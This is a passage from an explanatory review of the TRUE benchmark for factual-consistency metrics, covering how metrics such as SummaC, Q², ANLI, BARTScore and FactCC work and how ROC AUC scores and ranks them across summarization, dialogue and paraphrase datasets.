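ROUGE and BLEU also count matches but can take word order into account. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU measures the share of a text's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference.

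Some of the metrics compared in *TRUE*, such as BLEU, were designed to compare a system's output with a reference text written by a person, such as a professional translation. *TRUE* uses the source as the reference instead, which suits BLEU badly because it penalizes outputs shorter than the reference, and a summary is nearly always shorter than its source. With SummEval's median lengths, 61 words for the summary and 367 for the article, the standard penalty multiplies the score by about 0.007. Low scores alone do no harm, because TRUE mainly evaluates how a metric ranks texts, but the penalty varies with length and so can distort the ranking. An 80-word summary of the same article gets a multiplier about four times as large, whether or not it is accurate.

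Overlap metrics can even score inconsistent text higher than consistent text. In the XSum summaries of MNBM, token F1 with the source averages 0.079 for consistent summaries and 0.084 for inconsistent ones. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, GO FIGURE, that inserted errors into reference summaries and found that ROUGE sometimes scored the more corrupted versions higher. TRUE includes overlap metrics mainly as a baseline.

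### Embeddings, learned ratings and probabilities

BERTScore compares tokens (words or parts of words) by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. The language model BERT turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the benefit with the sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to that sentence than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with it.

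BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. As with token F1, there is a precision, a recall and an F1 version. *TRUE* uses precision. If the source has tokens *x*ᵢ and the text has *N* tokens *y*ⱼ, then

precision = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

This direction suits consistency because it doesn't penalize a text for leaving things out. But similarity is a poor measure of support. The metric would probably match "Mondays" to "Sundays" and treat the factual error almost like a synonym, because people use days of the week in similar sentences and their embeddings tend to be similar.

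BLEURT scores text using a BERT model trained on human ratings. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started with 1.8 million Wikipedia passages and made about 6.5 million altered versions by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a passage into another language and back. They trained BERT to predict several measures of how each altered version related to the original, including its BLEU score and the probability that one entails the other. They then trained it further on human ratings, mostly of machine translations.

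Those ratings concern overall quality. A model trained this way may penalize a summary for omissions, because a good translation conveys everything in the reference, while a good summary leaves out most of the source. It may also reward fluency, which is a poor indicator of factual accuracy.

BARTScore uses probability. BART is a model that reads one text and writes another, one token at a time. Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*, reasoned that such a model should find a good text likely. They don't let BART write anything. They feed it the source and the finished text, and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the source and the tokens before it. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the score as an average of logarithms. With the source *D* as the reference, it is

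BARTScore = (1/*N*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *D*).

Suppose BART gives "Mondays" a probability of 0.05 and each of the other ten words 0.9. The score is then −0.37, compared with −0.11 if all 11 words had a probability of 0.9, so the error lowers the score. But the accurate paraphrase can score even lower, because BART also gives low probabilities to unusual phrases. If each word of the paraphrase has a probability of 0.5, it scores −0.69. *TRUE* uses a version of BART trained further on paraphrases, which may reduce this problem.

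Another reason for caution is that a summarizer generates text to which it assigns high probability, so a metric based on a similar model may also assign high probability to the summarizer's mistakes. This could affect results on QAGS-XSum, where the summaries come from BART.

### Classifiers trained on artificial errors

A more direct approach would be to train a model on examples of consistent and inconsistent texts, but in 2019 no large labeled collection existed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) generated one automatically and used it to train FactCC.

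To train FactCC, Kryściński et al. took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. An unchanged sentence is consistent with its article, and so is a paraphrase, which they made by translating the sentence into another language and back. To make inconsistent sentences, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". For example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They also duplicated or deleted random words in both kinds of sentence, so that the model would tolerate the clumsy grammar of summaries written by real summarizers.

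This produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. The researchers then trained BERT to classify a sentence as consistent or inconsistent, given the whole article.

FactCC can only learn the kinds of errors that the rules produce. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate by rule. It also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it misses errors that depend on another sentence. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries, which reword the source heavily. This is unsurprising, because every training example started as a single sentence from the article. That choice suited the summarizers of the time, which mostly paraphrased single sentences.

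*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) introduced CTC, which uses a language model to create the errors in its training data. The researchers removed part of a text, had BART fill the gap without seeing the source, and labeled the new tokens as unsupported. They also generated paraphrases and labeled every token in them as supported. A model trained on this data estimates the probability that the source supports each token of a text, and CTC averages these estimates.

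The errors are more varied and natural than FactCC's, but some labels must be wrong, since BART will sometimes fill in the missing words correctly. Averaging also means that one unsupported word lowers the score only slightly. If the model gives "Mondays" a 0% probability of being supported and the other ten words 100%, the example text still scores 10/11, or 0.91.

For dialogue, Deng and colleagues recommend adding up the estimates instead of averaging them, because they want to measure how much a reply draws on the source, which is a different property from consistency. With a sum, a long reply with one false statement could outscore a short reply that is entirely correct. *TRUE* uses the average.

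### Inference on the whole text

Early attempts to use natural language inference (NLI) models as consistency metrics gave discouraging results. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and tested it on 503 labeled summary sentences. It scored 51.5 percent on a weighted accuracy measure where guessing scores 50 percent. FactCC scored 74.2 percent on the same measure.

The comparison may have been unfair to NLI. The researchers had removed all neutral examples from the training data, so the model learned to distinguish entailment from contradiction but was never trained on statements that merely lacked support.

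*TRUE* uses a much larger model, T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, and trains it on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset for which people deliberately wrote hypotheses that earlier models got wrong. The model takes the whole source as the premise and the whole text being scored as the hypothesis, and the score is the probability it assigns to entailment. It can take up to 2,048 tokens, enough for nearly every source in the benchmark.

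The probability of entailment matches TRUE's labels well, because unsupported additions and contradictions both lower it. In theory, it also follows the conjunctive rule, because a source entails two sentences together only if it entails each of them. For the museum text, an ideal model would return a value near 0.

Real models don't always follow this logic. Laban and colleagues describe a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source. When they gave an NLI model the whole document and summary, it assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

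### SummaC: sentence by sentence

Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the inputs. NLI datasets mostly consist of pairs of single sentences, while a news article may have 50. Their metric, SummaC, therefore splits both the source and the text into sentences and runs an NLI model on every pair. The results form a matrix in which *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails text sentence *j*. For the museum example it might look like this, with invented probabilities:

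| Source sentence | "The Alder Museum opened in 1974." | "Entry is free on Mondays." |
|---|---|---|
| The Alder Museum opened in 1974. | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| It holds 300 paintings by local artists. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Highest value** | **0.98** | **0.06** |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, so called because the step that combines the probabilities needs no training, keeps the highest value in each column. This is the support each text sentence gets from the source sentence that supports it best. It then averages these values over the *N* sentences of the text:

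SummaC = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ.

Here the score is (0.98 + 0.06)/2 = 0.52. Unlike a single probability for the whole text, the matrix also shows which sentence lowered the score.

Taking the maximum makes the metric sensitive to individual errors by the NLI model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts entailment for 1 percent of unrelated sentence pairs, and these errors are independent. In an article with 33 sentences, about the average in FactCC's test set, there is then a 28 percent chance that the model will wrongly predict that at least one of them entails an unsupported sentence.

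A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and converts the counts into a score, using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. It did better than the zero-shot version in Laban and colleagues' tests, but not in those of *TRUE*, which uses the zero-shot version for its main results.

Splitting texts into sentences helps some NLI models much more than others. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, across their six datasets. With a model trained only on MNLI, the zero-shot metric scored 56.4 percent on whole texts and 70.3 percent on pairs of sentences. With a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, it scored 72.1 percent either way. Training can apparently substitute for splitting, so it is less surprising that TRUE's ANLI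 model works on whole documents.

### Q²: asking questions

Q², which Honovich and colleagues developed for dialogue, is a question-based (QG-QA) metric like QAGS. It works in six steps:

1. It selects the names and noun phrases in the text as candidate answers.
2. A question generation model writes questions to which each candidate is the answer.
3. A question answering model answers each question using the text itself. If the result doesn't match the candidate, Q² discards the question. It also discards questions about the speaker's own life and opinions.
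4. The same model answers the remaining questions using the source, or reports that the source has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers. An exact match scores 1 and a missing answer scores 0. Otherwise, an NLI model takes the question with the source's answer as the premise and the question with the text's answer as the hypothesis. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0. If the result is neutral, the score is the token F1 of the two answers.
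6. It averages the scores.

For the museum text, the questions and answers might be as follows:

| Answer in the text | Question | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Museum | What opened in 1974? | The Alder Museum | 1 |
| 1974 | When did the Alder Museum open? | 1974 | 1 |
| Entry | What is free on Mondays? | None | 0 |
| Mondays | On which day is entry free? | Sundays | 0 |

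The average is 0.5. The third question contains the text's mistake, so the source has no correct answer to it. If the question answering model returns "Entry" anyway, the score rises to 0.75.

The fifth step uses NLI to compare answers because some, such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", mean the same thing but share no words. For one of the two dialogue systems that Honovich and colleagues studied, the NLI comparison raised the average score of consistent replies from 0.52 to 0.70, and that of inconsistent replies only from 0.16 to 0.24.

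If no question passes the third step, Q² applies the NLI model directly to the source and the reply, and scores entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. Q² used this fallback for 6 to 8 percent of the replies selected for labeling, but for about 20 percent of randomly chosen ones, which contain more small talk. Pronouns can also leave Q² without a usable question, because a reply such as "he won an album of his own in 2015" makes sense only with the earlier conversation.

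*TRUE* tests a larger version of Q², in which T5-11B generates the questions, answers them and compares the answers. This version is also less strict in the third step, accepting a question if the answer's token F1 with the candidate passes a threshold of 0.54.

Unlike TRUE's other metrics, Q² tries to filter out personal remarks, but it misses some. In one example, a system was given a source that describes purple as a color between blue and red, and it replied that purple was its favorite color and lies between red and blue. The reply used the source correctly, but Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and counted the mismatch with the source as an error.

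### QuestEval: questions in both directions

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates one set of questions from the summary and another from the source. The first set yields a precision score, much as in Q², but answers are compared only by token F1. The researchers acknowledge that this gives "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" a score of 0, even though they mean the same thing.

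The second set gives a recall score, which measures how many of the questions from the source the summary can answer. A trained model gives more weight to questions that a summary should cover. QuestEval's final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Recall measures whether a summary is informative, not whether it is consistent. The museum text omits the paintings, so it would lose points under QuestEval even if the day were right. Scialom and colleagues' own results suggest that including recall makes QuestEval worse at measuring consistency. On SummEval, the correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.42 for the full metric and 0.47 for precision alone. On QAGS-XSum, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.33. Precision alone would have been fairer to use in a comparison of consistency metrics, but *TRUE* describes the version it tested as measuring both consistency and relevance.

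### Should a metric take the average or the minimum?

SummaC and Q² both average scores across parts of a text, but under most of TRUE's labels, a text is consistent only if all of it is supported. One unsupported sentence lowers the average less in a longer text.

Suppose the museum text also contains the sentence "It holds 300 paintings by local artists", and SummaC scores that sentence at 0.97. The overall score rises from 0.52 to 0.67, although the error about Mondays remains. In a ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the average is 0.89. That summary would rank above a faithful two-sentence summary whose sentences each score only 0.85 because they are heavily reworded.

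In a real example from *TRUE*, the source says that French police had interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife Penelope over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text says the claims were that she "worked illegally". Everything else is right, so most of the questions Q² generates have the same answer in both texts, and the score is high.

Using the minimum sentence score would fix this. The museum text would then score 0.06 under SummaC with or without the sentence about paintings, and the faithful two-sentence summary would rank far above the ten-sentence one. *TRUE* suggests the minimum as a possible remedy, but warns that it would also reject more texts that are consistent.

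Laban and colleagues had already tried replacing the average over summary sentences with the minimum, and balanced accuracy fell from 72.1 to 68.8 percent. Even the maximum, which scores a summary by its best-supported sentence alone, did slightly better, at 69.1 percent.

The minimum does badly because it depends on a single score, which the NLI model may have gotten wrong. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5 percent of supported sentences, independently of one another, a faithful five-sentence summary has a 23 percent chance of receiving at least one wrongly low score. Averaging the scores would remove much of that error's effect.

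Q² would have the same problem if it gave each reply the minimum of its question scores. Honovich and colleagues report 341 questions about 150 consistent replies from one dialogue system. The model found no answer in the source for 15 percent of the questions, so about 52 questions scored 0. Each of these would reduce its reply's score to 0, so up to about a third of these consistent replies could get the lowest possible score.

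The better choice therefore depends on how reliable the individual comparisons are. These figures come from fairly small models, and the case for the minimum should get stronger as models improve. The choice also depends on the use, since someone filtering training data may be willing to discard some good examples to remove more bad ones.

### Where the designs fail

SummaC has trouble when a sentence combines facts from several places in the source. The museum source supports "The Alder Museum, which opened in 1974, is free on Sundays", but no single source sentence entails it. The first doesn't mention Sundays, and the third doesn't name the museum. Kryściński and colleagues had rejected comparisons between single sentences for this reason.

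Laban and colleagues tested blocks of two neighboring source sentences, and in most cases the results changed by less than a percentage point. Such blocks wouldn't help here, because the two relevant sentences aren't next to each other. A model that takes the whole source at once, such as TRUE's ANLI model, can in principle combine the two.

Q² can miss details that its questions don't cover. It selects only names and noun phrases as answers, so no question directly targets a verb, a "not" or an adverb. If the museum text said "Entry is not free on Sundays", Q² might generate the question "What is not free on Sundays?", and a weak question answering model would find "Entry" in the source, which would count as a match. Because the error is in the question, Q² catches it only if the model detects that the question doesn't fit the source. Sometimes the model does. When a reply called coffee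 "very acidic" and the source said "slightly acidic", Q² generated the question "What is very acidic?", and the model correctly found no answer.

Long sources seem to be hard for the three strongest metrics, ANLI, SummaC and Q². *TRUE* grouped examples by source length and found that each metric, including SummaC, which was designed for long documents, did worse above 200 tokens. Still, on sources of more than 500 tokens, ANLI and Q² ranked a consistent text above an inconsistent one more than 82 percent of the time.

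Length may not be the whole explanation, because nearly all the long sources in TRUE belong to the summarization datasets, which also involve a different task and different errors.

Metrics that make finer comparisons are slower. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues found that FactCC processed about 13,900 documents per minute, SummaC 430 and QuestEval 23. Q² also runs several models for each text, and in *TRUE* each of them has 11 billion parameters.

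## How does TRUE score the metrics, and which did best?

Almost all of these metrics return a number rather than a judgment of "consistent" or "inconsistent". To compare them with human labels, researchers must decide which scores count as consistent, and how they decide affects which metric ranks first.

### Ranking systems or catching errors

The usual measure in summarization research was system-level correlation. Researchers average each summarizer's metric scores over a set of articles, do the same with its human ratings, and then measure how well the two sets of averages agree across summarizers. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses Kendall's τ for the last step. If there are no ties, τ is the share of summarizer pairs that the metric and the human ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they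 rank in opposite orders. For example, 16 summarizers form 120 pairs, and a metric that orders 90 of them the same way people do has a τ of (90 − 30)/120 = 0.5.

Averages can hide individual mistakes. Suppose summarizers A, B and C write consistent summaries 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time, and a metric has only learned to recognize their styles. It gives all of A's summaries a score of 0.9, all of B's 0.7 and all of C's 0.5. Its system-level correlation is perfect, but it gives the same score to A's consistent and inconsistent summaries.

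The main objection in *TRUE* is that a correlation between averages is of little use to someone deciding whether to show a particular text to a reader or keep it as training data. An evaluator can rank systems well and still misjudge individual outputs. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), LLM judges of mathematical answers ranked models well by performance, but even a judge with 80 percent accuracy, which the study counts as strong, gets one verdict in five wrong.

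System-level correlation can also exaggerate how well a metric ranks systems. Deutsch's team surveyed recent summarization papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN and Daily Mail articles was only 0.5 points of ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. But the systems used to test metrics include very good and very bad ones, which are easy to tell apart. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE correlated with human ratings at 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm, another collection of rated summaries. Over pairs at most 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the correlations were 0.08 and 0. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

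These figures come from ratings of relevance and content, not consistency, and a fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24, so the exact values are uncertain. The underlying problem also occurs outside summarization. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that a few outlying systems could radically change the conclusions about a machine translation metric. Similarly, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) says that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation for an LLM judge of search results even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

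The statistic is also noisy when there are few systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems and found τ values from 0.167 to 0.889. All of these values could have arisen if the judges' disagreements with people were random, so the ranking alone couldn't show whether a judge had a systematic bias.

An earlier paper by Deutsch's team, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), also defines an intermediate option, summary-level correlation, which compares summaries of the same article and then averages over articles. But neither system-level nor summary-level correlation would work for much of TRUE. People or simple programs wrote most of the texts in FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, so there are no systems to rank. Each QAGS dataset has only one summarizer. BEGIN and the Q² dataset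 have two systems each, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

TRUE evaluates only how well metrics detect individual errors. System-level correlation still matters to someone choosing between two summarizers, because a metric that is good at catching individual errors can misjudge a system's overall error rate.

### How to calculate ROC AUC

TRUE treats a metric as a detector of inconsistent texts. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores below it. Two rates describe the result:

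- the true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of inconsistent texts that the detector flags;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of consistent texts that it flags.

Raising the threshold never lowers the true positive rate (TPR) or the false positive rate (FPR). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve.

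Suppose a metric gives three consistent texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts scores of 0.6 and 0.2. These are the possible outcomes:

| Flag texts that score below | TPR | FPR | √(TPR × (1 − FPR)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The curve's height is 1/2 for FPR from 0 to 1/3, and 1 for FPR from 1/3 to 1. The area under it is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

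Counting pairs is a quicker way to get the same number. Three consistent and two inconsistent texts form six pairs, and the consistent text scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the inconsistent text scores 0.6. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect metric gets 1. TRUE multiplies these values by 100.

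ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so TRUE can compare BARTScore's negative logarithms with an NLI model's probabilities without converting them to a common scale or choosing a threshold. Laban and colleagues had earlier used balanced accuracy as the main measure for their benchmark, with a separate threshold for each dataset, and ROC AUC as a secondary measure.

*TRUE* also reports accuracy, which requires a threshold. For each dataset, it picks the threshold that maximizes the geometric mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, shown in the last column of the table. In the example, this is any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7. The geometric mean favors a balance between the two rates. A detector that catches 90 percent of inconsistent texts and correctly passes 50 percent of consistent ones gets 0.67, while one that gets 70 percent on both gets 0.70, although the ordinary average is 0.70 in both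 cases.

### What the area leaves out

Users of a detector often want to know its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are inconsistent. *TRUE* uses "precision" in its introduction to mean how often a method rejects consistent texts, but that is the false positive rate. Precision also depends on how common inconsistent texts are, which ROC AUC doesn't take into account.

Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of inconsistent texts and 20 percent of consistent ones. In SummEval, 18.4 percent of the 1,600 summaries are inconsistent. The detector would flag about 235 of the inconsistent summaries and 261 of the consistent ones, so its precision would be 47 percent. In MNBM, 89.8 percent of the 2,500 summaries are inconsistent. The same detector would flag 1,796 of the inconsistent summaries and 51 of the consistent ones, for a precision of 97 percent.

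The pattern reverses for unflagged texts, where 95 percent of the summaries that pass would be consistent in SummEval but only 31 percent in MNBM, because 449 inconsistent summaries would pass along with 204 consistent ones. A detector with the same two rates could thus be a decent filter for one collection and a poor one for the other. At an error rate of 12 percent, about the share of fabricated sentences in Ding and colleagues' 2025 data, only 35 percent of flagged texts would contain errors.

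In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used effects like this to argue for plotting precision against recall when one class is rare. In their example, a classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 on two datasets of 20 items each, but its precision is 0.6 when half the items are positive and 0.33 when a quarter are.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that the area under the precision-recall curve is therefore the better measure for comparing models. They show that

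ROC AUC = 1 − the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive example in turn.

In the example above, the positives are the two inconsistent texts. Flagging only the most suspicious text, which scored 0.2, gives an FPR of 0. Flagging every text with a score up to and including 0.6 gives an FPR of 1/3. The average is 1/6, and subtracting it from 1 again gives 5/6. The formula for the precision-recall area is similar, but it divides each FPR by the share of all texts that the detector flags at that threshold. Mistakes among the most suspicious texts therefore count for more in the precision-recall area, while ROC AUC weights all ranking mistakes equally.

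The better measure depends on the use. If an editor has time to check only the 20 most suspicious summaries, mistakes at the top of the list matter most. TRUE compares metrics without a particular use in mind, and McDermott and colleagues argue that there is then no reason to value one correction over another. That seems right and supports TRUE's choice. But anyone using one of these metrics still has to work out its precision at their own error rate.

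Metrics with the same ROC AUC can also behave very differently. Suppose metric A catches 60 percent of inconsistent texts with no false alarms but ranks the rest at random. Suppose metric B has to flag 40 percent of consistent texts to catch every inconsistent one, and its ROC curve rises in a straight line to that point. Both have a ROC AUC of 0.8. Metric A is better for showing warnings to readers, who will soon ignore warnings that are often false, and metric B is better for cleaning training data when there is plenty of data to spare.

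The accuracy results show how much the threshold matters. With *TRUE*'s thresholds, the highest accuracy is 69.6 percent on MNBM and 79.4 percent on SummEval. A program that always answered "inconsistent" on MNBM and "consistent" on SummEval would get 89.8 and 81.6 percent. *TRUE* chooses thresholds for balance rather than accuracy, so these results don't mean the metrics are useless. However, it also chooses them separately for each dataset using that dataset's labels, and someone with a new collection of texts wouldn't have labels for it.

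### A hidden shortcut in pooled data

In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues correlated metric scores with human judgments of individual summaries, though *TRUE* cites it as an example of work that relies on system-level correlation. They also corrected for a problem that ROC AUC doesn't address.

The data from Pagnoni's team combines summaries from several summarizers and two news collections. Over the whole dataset, the scores of FEQA, a question-based metric, appeared to rise with the human judgments, but they hardly did so within each combination of summarizer and collection. The scores had mostly reflected differences between these groups. The team therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing the effects of the summarizer and the collection, and FEQA's was 0.00.

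TRUE's scores for FRANK have no such correction. Pagnoni's team reported errors in 43 percent of the 1,250 CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92 percent of the 1,000 XSum summaries. By checking only whether a summary has more than one sentence, a program could give every CNN and Daily Mail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0. About 90 percent of the consistent summaries would then get a 1 and 63 percent of the inconsistent ones a 0, for a ROC AUC of about 77. On the part of FRANK that TRUE uses, token F1 scores 76.1 and FactCC 76.4, so neither result is evidence that the metric can spot an error. The best metrics score close to 90, which this shortcut alone can't explain.

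### The results in 2022

The table shows ROC AUC on the development sets for BARTScore, token F1, the three strongest metrics in *TRUE*'s main comparison, and an ensemble that averages those three metrics' scores. "ANLI" is the 11-billion-parameter NLI model that reads the whole source at once.

| Dataset | ANLI | SummaC | Q² | BARTScore | Token F1 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 91.2 |
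| SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 73.5 | 61.4 | 82.9 |
| MNBM | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 76.6 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 80.9 | 63.8 | 87.7 |
| QAGS-XSum | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| Q² dataset | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 77.5 | 51.1 | 91.2 |
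| **Average of these nine** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **80.7** | **72.2** | **63.8** | **86.0** |
| FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 64.1 | 51.8 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 63.2 | 61.4 | 96.1 |

The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes reworked examples from FEVER. SummaC's 97.9 on VitaminC therefore reflects how well it learned that dataset rather than how well it handles new texts. The ensemble's scores on these two datasets have a similar problem because it includes SummaC.

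The other metrics in the main comparison did no better than BARTScore. BLEURT, BERTScore and QuestEval each averaged 71.4. FactCC, which was designed to detect inconsistency, averaged 66.7, lower than the 69.2 for ROUGE-L, which only matches words. ROUGE-L also beat token F1 by more than five points, mostly because of PAWS, where it scored 82.2 and token F1 scored 51.1. Many of the false paraphrases in PAWS contain the right words in the wrong order, and ROUGE-L, unlike token F1, is sensitive to word order.

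*TRUE* concludes that large NLI models and question-based metrics clearly perform best, with BARTScore next. The appendix weakens this conclusion with results for CTC, the metric that estimates support token by token. Honovich's team learned of CTC only after the paper had been accepted. It averaged 79.4, just 1.3 points below Q², although it is neither an NLI model nor a question-based metric and uses BERT, a far smaller model than those used by ANLI and Q².

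### Is there a winner?

The three leading averages are within a point of each other. Honovich's team used bootstrap resampling to test whether the difference between the best and second-best metrics on each dataset was likely due to chance. This method draws many random samples from a dataset, with replacement, and checks how consistently one metric beats the other across them.

The best metric's lead was statistically significant on six datasets. ANLI won on MNBM, FEVER and VitaminC, though the comparisons on the last two excluded SummaC. Q² won on DialFact, PAWS and its own dataset. A lead of 1.5 points was significant on PAWS, which has 8,000 examples, but a lead of 5.7 points was not significant on QAGS-XSum, which has 239.

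Q²'s win on its own dataset is the least secure of the six results. It was significant only at the 5 percent level, while the others reached 1 percent. Laban and colleagues, whose procedure TRUE follows, had tightened their criterion because they ran several tests, but *TRUE* doesn't mention such a correction. If 11 independent tests compared equally good metrics, there would be a 43 percent chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level. CTC also scored higher than Q² on the Q² dataset, 85.3 to 80.9, but was not part of the test.

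The overall ranking of the metrics depends on the mix of datasets. ANLI does better than Q² on the five summarization datasets, averaging 82.7 to 77.9, but worse on the three dialogue datasets, averaging 77.7 to 82.2. ANLI comes first overall because there are more summarization datasets. If summarization, dialogue and paraphrase counted equally, Q² would lead with 83.3, followed by SummaC with 83.2 and ANLI with 82.3.

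Only FRANK, BEGIN, DialFact, PAWS and VitaminC have a separate test portion, and TRUE leaves VitaminC out of both its development and test averages. On the other four test sets, SummaC averaged 86.2, Q² 85.2 and ANLI 83.8. ANLI had the best overall development average but came last of the three here, mainly because MNBM and QAGS-XSum, where it had its largest leads, have no test portion. This isn't a failure to generalize, since the three metrics ranked in the same order on the development portions of these four datasets, with averages of 85.9, 85.8 and 84.0.

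The results by task are therefore a better basis than the averages for choosing between these three metrics. In 2022, they gave developers reason to prefer ANLI for news summarization and Q² or SummaC for dialogue.

### Combining the metrics

The ensemble of ANLI, SummaC and Q² averaged 86.0, 4.5 points above ANLI alone, and beat each of its members on eight of the nine datasets. MNBM was the exception, because SummaC and Q² were much weaker there than ANLI.

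Pairs of metrics also beat any single one. The average score was 83.8 for ANLI with SummaC, 84.7 for ANLI with Q², and 84.9 for SummaC with Q². The pairs that include Q² did better, which makes sense because ANLI and SummaC both apply NLI directly to the source and the text. For this reason, *TRUE* calls the NLI and Q² approaches complementary and recommends using both.

Honovich's team examined the 25,761 cases in which the ensemble was right and at least one of its three metrics was wrong. In 85.2 percent of them, only one metric was wrong, and the other two outweighed it. In 14.6 percent, two were wrong, but the third was confident enough to outweigh them. The team also examined 100 of these cases by hand. In 47, a single metric was wrong with a score close to the threshold. In another 36, a single metric was wrong by a wide margin.

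Still, the three metrics share many of their mistakes. Each was right about 75 percent of the time with TRUE's thresholds. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84 percent of the time, but the ensemble's accuracy was 79.2 percent. Some texts are apparently either hard for all three or mislabeled.

### Does a larger model help?

*TRUE* also tested smaller versions of three metrics. Replacing T5-11B with the much smaller T5-Large lowered ANLI's average from 81.5 to 76.8. BLEURT's average fell from 71.4 to 67.7 with a smaller model, and BERTScore's fell from 71.4 to 70.1. The larger BERTScore model also came from a different family and had been trained on NLI data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

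Honovich's team took these results as a hint that even larger models would do better. But SummaC's average was only 0.1 points lower than ANLI's, with a much smaller NLI model. SummaC's model is about as large as BERT-Large, which has some 340 million parameters, or roughly 3 percent as many as T5-11B. Splitting the text into sentences may have compensated for the smaller size, and the training data may have helped too. In Laban's experiments with a smaller BERT model, switching from the photo-caption corpus to MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, raised SummaC's balanced accuracy from 66.6 to 69.5 percent. Going from base-size to large models added 1.3 points on average.

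### Long sources

The three leading metrics did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens, but nearly all of those sources are news articles. Honovich's team measured the effect by drawing 1,000 examples from each of six length groups, without separating the datasets.

The group with more than 500 tokens is even narrower. SummEval's longest source has 540 tokens and QAGS-XSum's has 520, so almost all of the examples must come from FRANK and MNBM. About a third of FRANK's summaries are consistent, but only a tenth of MNBM's are. A metric can therefore gain points in the pooled group just by scoring FRANK's summaries higher than MNBM's. This may be why Q² scored above 82 on the longest sources, a result *TRUE* describes as surprising, even though it scored only 68.7 on MNBM as a whole. Measuring the effect of length within each dataset would have been more informative.

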